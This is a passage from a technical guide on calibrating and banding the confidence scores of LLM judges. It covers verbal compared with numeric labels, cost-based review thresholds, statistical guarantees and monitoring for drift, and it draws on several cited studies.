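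Much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as another marker. Without those sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but stayed the same for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of these models could tell a hedged sentence from an unhedged one more reliably than they could tell "perhaps" from "probably".

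This helps reconcile the result with *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025), which found no consistent order across datasets. The earlier paper also used a different measure, scoring each marker by how often the model's answers were right rather than how well they agreed.

Newer models did not use a wider range of meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had among the smallest errors on other datasets, but their markers also had the most similar values. If every phrase means roughly 0.9, the value of each phrase is easy to predict but gives little information. A prompt telling models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty made the values even more similar in all four models tested.

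These results come from phrases that models chose freely while answering. Picking from three defined labels is easier, and a judge may do it more consistently. A team can check this by comparing the accuracy of each label across its own tasks.

### Labels computed from token probabilities

Software can also derive a label without asking the judge how confident it is. Wagner, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Uncertainty Quantification Method for LLM-as-a-Judge*, test whether an argument for a different verdict can sway the judge. For the Danube answer, the judge would first write one assessment arguing that the answer is correct and another arguing that it is incorrect. The software then inserts each assessment into the judge's prompt and reads the probability of each verdict:

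| Verdict | After the case for "correct" | After the case for "incorrect" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| "incorrect" | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The verdict gets the label "low uncertainty" if exactly one option's average reaches a threshold and that option is the judge's original verdict. With a threshold of 0.80, these invented figures meet both conditions. If the judge had followed whichever argument it read, both averages would be near 0.50 and the label would be "high uncertainty".

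For n options, the method needs n assessments and n² probability readings, a total of 6 calls for two possible verdicts and 30 for a five-point scale. It also needs token probabilities, which many current models do not provide.

Across five datasets and three judges, the accuracy of verdicts labelled "low uncertainty" ranged from 26% to 100%. All six results of 100% came from settings where fewer than a tenth of the verdicts got that label. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 70B was right on 91% of verdicts with low uncertainty and 50% of those with high uncertainty. On news summaries, the figures were 26% and 24%, so the label was almost useless there.

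Wagner and colleagues also tuned the threshold separately for each dataset and judge, so the same label reflected different cutoffs. If they tuned it on the records they used for testing, the accuracy figures are too high. The judges are old, but a current team would have the same problem if it reused a threshold without checking it, because a computed label can be reproducible without being accurate.

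### Asking for a label or a number

The main argument for asking for a number is that a team can test it. The team can check whether about 70% of the verdicts scored 0.70 are correct, whereas "high" has no fixed value to check. Software can also turn a number into a label, and the team can later move the boundary between labels without running the judge again. If the judge gives only a label, the team can't recover a number from it.

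Numeric confidence scores add less precision over verbal labels than they appear to, because models use only a few round values. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, models that rated their confidence numerically used at most 11 levels, compared with six for verbal labels. Neither format was consistently better. When models rated whole words, numbers gave higher recall than labels with Llama 3 70B and lower recall with Aya 23. When they rated tokens, the pattern reversed.

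Token probabilities, where available, can restore some of the lost detail. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) averages over the digits the model might have written, weighted by probability. Suppose a model writes "95", but the first digit had a 0.6 probability of being 9 and a 0.4 probability of being 8, with 5 certain to follow. The method records 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 85 = 91. The same approach could work for labels, but only if someone first gave each label a number.

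Labels have an advantage over scores when a team has few checked records. With 150 records spread over three labels, the team can estimate each label's accuracy from about 50 records. If the same 150 were spread over 20 scores, most scores would have too few records for an estimate, although software could group the scores first.

For most records, it makes sense to ask the judge for a number and have software compute the band. If the quality of the evidence matters, it needs its own field with its own definition. The record that seemed to contradict itself would then look like this:

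```json
{
  "verdict": "incorrect",
  "confidence": 0.55,
  "band": "low",
  "evidence": "robust"
}
```

A reviewer can now see that the verdict is close to a coin toss and that gathering more evidence probably won't settle it.

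## How band boundaries are chosen

Software that turns a confidence score into "low", "medium" or "high" needs two boundaries. A team can set them by any of at least four methods, and the same label means very different things depending on the method.

| Rule | Example | What it promises | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | "High" starts at 0.80 and "medium" at 0.50 | Labels that are easy to explain | No link to accuracy |
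| Equal shares | The top third of scores is "high" | A predictable amount of review | A label depends on the other records in the batch |
| Target accuracy | At least 95% of "high" verdicts are right | The average accuracy of a band | The target may be out of reach, and the average can hide weak records |
| Costs of actions | "High" means that accepting the verdict is cheapest | The lowest expected cost | It needs calibrated scores and realistic costs |

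The earlier sample of 200 checked verdicts shows the differences. In that sample, 80 of 100 verdicts were right at a score of 0.9, and 50 of 100 were right at 0.6. The round numbers in the table put the verdicts at 0.6 in "medium", although 50% accuracy is no better than guessing on a yes/no item. Another judge's "medium" verdicts might be right 90% of the time. Since graders' scores cluster near the top of the scale, round boundaries can also put nearly every record in "high".

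Splitting this sample into equal thirds by score doesn't work. The top third would be 67 records, but 100 records share the top score, so software would have to choose among them arbitrarily. The rule also ignores the judge's accuracy. It would label a third of the verdicts "low" and a third "high" whether the judge got 97% of them right or only 20%. Equal shares do suit a team with a fixed number of reviewers, who can check, say, the 50 most doubtful records each day.

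Setting a target accuracy bases the label on evidence, but this sample allows only two possible boundaries. Accepting only the verdicts scored 0.9 gives 80% accuracy, and accepting all of them gives 65%, so neither boundary reaches 90%. Even when a band meets its target, some of its records may be much less accurate. If 90 records are right 98% of the time and 10 are right 68% of the time, the band averages 95%, and all 100 get the label "high".

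If scores were perfectly calibrated, a team could set the boundary directly from the error rate it was willing to accept. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that accepting only scores of 0.8 or more would then keep the error rate below 0.2. The number of answers the team could accept would still depend on discrimination.

### Working out the cost rule

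The cost rule starts from what happens to a record in each band. Suppose that accepting a wrong verdict costs 20. A light review, such as a quick look at the judge's reasoning, costs 1 and catches half of the errors. A full review costs 4 and catches all of them. If p is the probability that the verdict is right, the expected costs are:

- Accept: 20(1 − p)
- Light review: 1 + 10(1 − p)
- Full review: 4

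The light review has a 10 in its formula because half of the errors slip through at a cost of 20 each. Accepting and light review cost the same when 10(1 − p) = 1, which gives p = 0.9. Light and full review cost the same when 10(1 − p) = 3, which gives p = 0.7. The boundaries are therefore 0.9 and 0.7:

| Band | Probability of being right | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.9 or more | Accept |
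| Medium | 0.7 to 0.9 | Light review |
| Low | Below 0.7 | Full review |

The Danube record has a stated confidence of 0.90, which would be just enough for the "high" band. But recalibration lowers this judge's 0.90 to 0.80, so the record is "medium". Accepting it has an expected loss of 4, compared with 3 for a light review.

Recalibrating the scores lowers the total cost for the 200 records from 800 to 700. With recalibrated scores, the team gives the 100 verdicts at 0.9 a light review, which costs 100, and the ten errors it misses cost another 200. A full review of the other 100 verdicts costs 400. With the original scores, the team accepts the first 100 verdicts along with their 20 errors, and the total is 800, as much as a full review of all 200 records would cost.

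The general formulas show which assumptions matter. Let L be the cost of an accepted error, r the cost of a light review, c the share of errors it catches, and F the cost of a full review:

upper boundary = 1 − r / (cL)

lower boundary = 1 − (F − r) / ((1 − c)L)

If an accepted error costs 40 instead of 20, the boundaries rise to 0.95 and 0.85. If the cost stays at 20 but the light review catches only a quarter of the errors, both formulas give 0.80 and the medium band disappears. Teams often know roughly what reviews cost but have never measured how many errors a light review catches. They can measure this by mixing records with known errors into the reviewers' work.

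The two kinds of mistake may also carry different losses. Suppose wrongly marking an answer "incorrect" carries a loss of only 5, because the user can appeal. The upper boundary for "incorrect" verdicts is then 0.6, and a full review is never worthwhile. Using the same pair of boundaries for both verdicts would waste reviewers' time.

### When an interval crosses a boundary

The 0.80 is an estimate. With 80 of 100 verdicts right, its Wilson interval runs from 0.71 to 0.87, entirely within the medium band. With 8 of 10 right, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.94 and includes parts of all three bands. A team needs a policy for such cases, and three are reasonable.

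The first policy is to use the best estimate and give the record a light review. Each action's expected loss is linear in p, so only the average of the plausible values of p affects the choice. This policy has the lowest long-run loss if the estimates are right on average.

Another policy is to use the lower end of the interval. At 0.49 the record is "low" and gets a full review, which costs 4 whatever the judge's true accuracy. A light review would have an expected cost of 6.1 if that accuracy were 0.49. The cautious policy makes sense when an accepted error could do lasting harm, but if the accuracy were 0.94, the full review would still cost 4, while accepting the verdict would have an expected cost of 1.2.

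The third policy is to assign no band until the interval fits inside one, and to review everything fully in the meantime. This works well for a new judge, because each full review also produces a label that narrows the interval. At an observed accuracy of 0.80, the interval needs about 85 labels to fit between 0.7 and 0.9. If the true accuracy is almost exactly 0.9, the interval may never fit, but then accepting and light review are nearly equally good, and the team can choose either.

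### Scores that can't support a boundary

These rules all assume that the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) compared scores by how many answers each would let a team accept without review. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer appears in a given passage. Automatic rules marked 81% of the answers correct.

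The simplest score was a self-score, a field in the JSON record where the model states the probability that its own answer is right. The researchers compared it with several alternatives, including these:

- A judge score, from a separate call in which the same model gives a reason and then a probability.
- Laya, an open model that returns a probability without writing any text.
- Token confidence, averaged over the tokens of the answer field alone.
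- A text classifier, trained on the question, passage and answer, for use with closed models.
- A probe, trained on the model's hidden state at the last token.

The last three columns give the automation rate, the share of answers a team could accept while keeping their accuracy at the target.

| Score | ECE | AUROC | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-score | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
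| Judge score | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya | 0.07 | 0.74 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Token confidence | 0.11 | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Text classifier (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Probe | 0.22 | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

The self-score tied for the lowest ECE but was useless for automation. It took only eight distinct values, most of them close to the model's overall accuracy, and no threshold selected a group of answers that were 90% right.

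The probe had a much higher ECE because its scores were too low. The researchers had trained it with extra weight on wrong answers, and its training questions had fewer accepted answers than its test questions. Recalibration reduced its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006, but recalibration could not have fixed the self-score, which ranked the answers badly.

At a threshold of 0.53, the probe accepted 62.1% of the answers, and 95% of those were correct. The threshold is far below 0.95 partly because the scores were too low and partly because the 95% target applies to the average accepted answer, not to the most doubtful one. The answers left for people to review were wrong 43% of the time, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewing them was more useful than reviewing answers at random.

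In these figures, moving from a 95% target to a 90% target adds 23.4% of all answers to the accepted group, but only about 77% of the added answers are right. Suppose an accepted error costs 20, a full review costs 4, and there is no light review. Handling 100 answers then costs about 214 with the 95% target, 229 with the 90% target and 270 with the 97% target, compared with 400 for reviewing them all. Alves and Vermeersch suggest setting the target by the severity of an error, with a high target for patient records and a lower one for support tickets, and the cost rule gives a way to calculate it.

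A threshold chosen and tested on the same answers can look better than it is, so the researchers also chose thresholds on nine tenths of the answers and tested them on the rest. The probe still automated 61.9% at the 95% target. But one of the other text classifiers, with a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

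The probe's advantage shrank on six new sets of questions, where the model was right 65% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Choosing a new threshold on the new questions restored 95% accuracy, but lowered the automation rate to 20.7%. That rate is a best case, because the researchers chose and tested the threshold on the same answers. No other score they tested automated more than 0.4% of the new answers at the 95% accuracy target.

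The study tested only one model, which also served as the judge and, at 2 billion parameters, is tiny by current standards. Stronger models' stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, as seen in the AUROCs of up to 0.79 on MMLU-Pro, so their self-scores should support better thresholds than this model's did. Nearly all the main results come from finding answers in a passage, and the 164 questions on common misconceptions were too few to rank the methods. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, a consultancy that funded the study and sells AI services, and they have not published their code.

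*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found the opposite for a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which was given 1,000 legal questions, some with no right option. When no option was right, the model still picked one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 0.91. Its ECE was 0.29, far worse than that of Gemma's self-score. Yet rejecting every answer with a confidence below 0.90 greatly reduced the wrong picks, to about the level of a specialized decision model. The score was badly calibrated but still useful with a suitable threshold, though the paper notes that a team needs labeled data to find one.

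### Thresholds with statistical guarantees

A threshold may reach its target on a labeled sample by luck, especially if a team tried many thresholds and kept the best. Guaranteed thresholds account for this. The team sets a maximum error rate α for accepted verdicts and a small chance δ that the procedure picks a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α.

The calculation begins with an upper bound on the error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest true error rate that would still have at least a δ chance of producing so few errors. If m accepted verdicts contain no errors, the bound is:

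1 − δ^(1/m)

With δ = 0.05, a team needs 59 consecutive correct verdicts to bring the bound below 5%. For the 100 verdicts at 0.9, of which 20 were wrong, the bound is about 28%, so the team can guarantee an accuracy of only about 72%, even though it observed 80%.

The team also needs a safe way to try several thresholds. In fixed-sequence testing, the team starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping the first time the bound exceeds α. The team can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

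In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared such thresholds with the common practice of taking scores at face value. They used four human-preference datasets, with a target of 85% agreement with people, 500 labeled comparisons for calibration, and 1,000 random splits of the data. When they accepted GPT-4's verdicts at a confidence of 0.85 or more, agreement never reached 85% on two of the datasets and reached it in at most 36% of the runs on the other two.

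Fixed-sequence testing did better but often fell short of its guarantee of success in 90% of runs. The researchers used cascades, in which a small judge passes low-confidence comparisons to a larger one. With token confidence, success rates ranged from 0% to 87%. They then trained a small network to rank comparisons by how likely the judge was to agree with people. This raised the range to 43% to 95%, with rates above 90% in two of eight settings. The method takes a lot of computation, since the network's inputs can require up to 155 runs of the judge for each comparison.

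Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to scores for which higher confidence doesn't consistently mean higher agreement with people. That can't be the whole explanation, because the argument about the first bad threshold holds even when agreement rises and falls. Some failures probably come from the test samples, in which agreement can fall below 85% by chance, but chance can't explain a success rate of 0%. The cascade may be partly responsible, since the larger judges see only the comparisons that were difficult for smaller ones, and a threshold that is safe for ordinary comparisons may be too lenient for those.

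Thresholds become harder to set when a judge picks the best of many responses, because its confidence is split among more options. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the judge first produces a shortlist. Conformal prediction sets the length of the shortlist so that, at least 90% of the time, it contains the response people prefer. The software then accepts the judge's choice only if its lead over the rest of the shortlist is large enough.

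With ten responses and a target of 81% agreement, the two-step method met the target in 90% to 97% of runs, compared with 48% to 79% for single-threshold methods. It also accepted more of the choices. For example, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it accepted 64% to 72%, while the best single-threshold method accepted 50% to 58%. The combined guarantee depends on the extra assumption that the shortlist is no less reliable for the choices the software accepts. The researchers tested this assumption but could not prove it.

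A guarantee can also cover more than one kind of action. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets two thresholds for judges that check factual answers without a reference answer. If the judge's confidence meets the first threshold, the software accepts its verdict. Otherwise, the software searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the judge's confidence still doesn't meet the second threshold, the software leaves the answer for a person. The software chooses both thresholds together to accept as many verdicts as possible while keeping the Clopper–Pearson bound at or below α.

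In tests with four small judges and four sets of questions, the average error rate never exceeded the target. Searching made a large difference in some settings. When Qwen3-8B judged answers to questions that people had typed into Google, searching raised the automation rate from 7% to 82% with a permitted error rate of 20%. With a permitted error rate of 5%, however, the automation rate was between 0% and 21% in every setting, so a band can be guaranteed to be accurate and still contain few records.

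The amount of labeled data also affects the automation rate. Reducing the calibration set from 1,000 answers to 200 cut the rate from 49% to 25% when Qwen3-8B judged answers to questions that combine several facts, with a permitted error rate of 15%. The error rate stayed within the permitted level because a smaller sample gives a higher bound on the error rate, so the software accepts fewer answers.

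Two details weaken this guarantee. It applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the main method searches many pairs for the best one, though Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The guarantee also depends on the verdicts treated as correct, which came from another small model that compared each answer with a reference. When the researchers required an exact match with the reference instead, the automation rate for one judge fell from 56% to 0%.

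### What rounding to a band loses

A band stores less information than a score, which can reduce accuracy. Replacing a calibrated probability p with its band's midpoint m raises the expected Brier score by (p − m)². For a record at 0.88 in a medium band with a midpoint of 0.80, the increase is 0.0064.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy was lost when forecasts from a tournament about world politics were rounded to bands. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions and rounded each to the midpoint of its band. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score for all questions, followed by the median.

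| Forecasters | Seven bands, from ICD 203 | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% / 0.9% | 11.8% / 7.3% | 31.4% / 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% / 0.6% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 15.0% / 9.9% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% / 1.7% | 236.1% / 54.7% | 562.0% / 141.7% |

Superforecasters, the top 2% of participants each year, lost the most accuracy because their forecasts contained the most information. Their percentage losses also look large because their original scores were so low (a median of 0.032, where lower is better) that even a small increase is a large proportion. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to force a good judge's scores into three bands, though a poor judge would lose less.

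The position of the boundaries mattered as well as their number. Superforecasters lost 6.1% on average with the seven ranges of ICD 203, the US intelligence directive, but 40.4% with seven ranges of equal width. The directive's ranges are narrow at both ends of the scale, so they separate 97% from 90%. A judge whose scores bunch near the top likewise needs narrower bands there.

Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers people had already given, so they did not test how people would have used words. The forecasts also concerned events a few months ahead, not the quality of text, but rounding works the same way for any probability.

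Replacing a score with a band loses detail, but this doesn't matter if the band is used only to choose among the actions that set its boundaries. Under the cost rule, records at 0.72 and 0.88 both get a light review, and their exact scores wouldn't change that. One reason to store the score along with the band is that the boundaries may later move. If the cost of an accepted error doubles, for example, the record at 0.88 stays "medium" but the one at 0.72 becomes "low".

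### Re-checking the boundaries

Boundaries can become wrong even if the judge and its prompt stay the same, because the mix of items changes. Suppose that 81% of a judge's verdicts are right and that a score of 0.90 is calibrated. Harder items then arrive, and overall accuracy falls to 65%. If right verdicts still get the same range of scores as before, and so do wrong ones, the odds at every score shrink by the same factor:

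(0.65 / 0.35) / (0.81 / 0.19) = 0.436

The odds at 0.90 were 9 to 1 and are now about 3.9 to 1, a probability of 0.80. Verdicts that the cost rule accepted last month now need a light review. The accuracy figures are Gemma's in the study by Alves and Vermeersch, where the score ranges also changed, so the real shift was more complicated.

Replacing the judge can change the kind of error as well as the rate. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used a DeepSeek model as its main judge and then graded everything again with Claude Sonnet 5. The judges agreed on 91.6% of a sample of 3,000 responses, yet switching to Claude raised the tested models' scores by 4 to 15 points. Judged against a person's labels, DeepSeek tended to reject good answers, while Claude tended to accept bad ones. Boundaries designed for DeepSeek would therefore send many "incorrect"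 verdicts to reviewers, while boundaries for Claude should send more of the "correct" ones.

Some changes don't require new thresholds. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months and found that most of the top results had changed or moved. The old thresholds still kept the error rate below its target, and the automation rate changed by no more than six percentage points. But the researchers say that a new task, judge or model under test requires a fresh calibration.

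A team can keep a few hundred labeled items and rerun the judge on them after every change to the model or prompt. That set won't reveal changes in the incoming material, so the team also needs labels for recent records, including some in the "high" band. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people regularly check a fraction of the high-confidence answers, both to detect drift and to supply data for retraining.

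A random sample of 100 verdicts can reveal a large drop in accuracy but may miss a small one. If "high" verdicts are supposed to be 95% right and people find 12 errors in the sample, the chance of seeing that many by luck is below 1%. If accuracy has fallen only to 92%, the sample will contain about eight errors, which is not unusual for a band that is still 95% right.

The share of records in each band is easier to track because it requires no labels. If "high" verdicts rise from 60% to 80% of records after a model update, either the judge has improved or its scores have inflated, and the team should check which. Equal-share bands hide such a change because each band always holds the same share of records.
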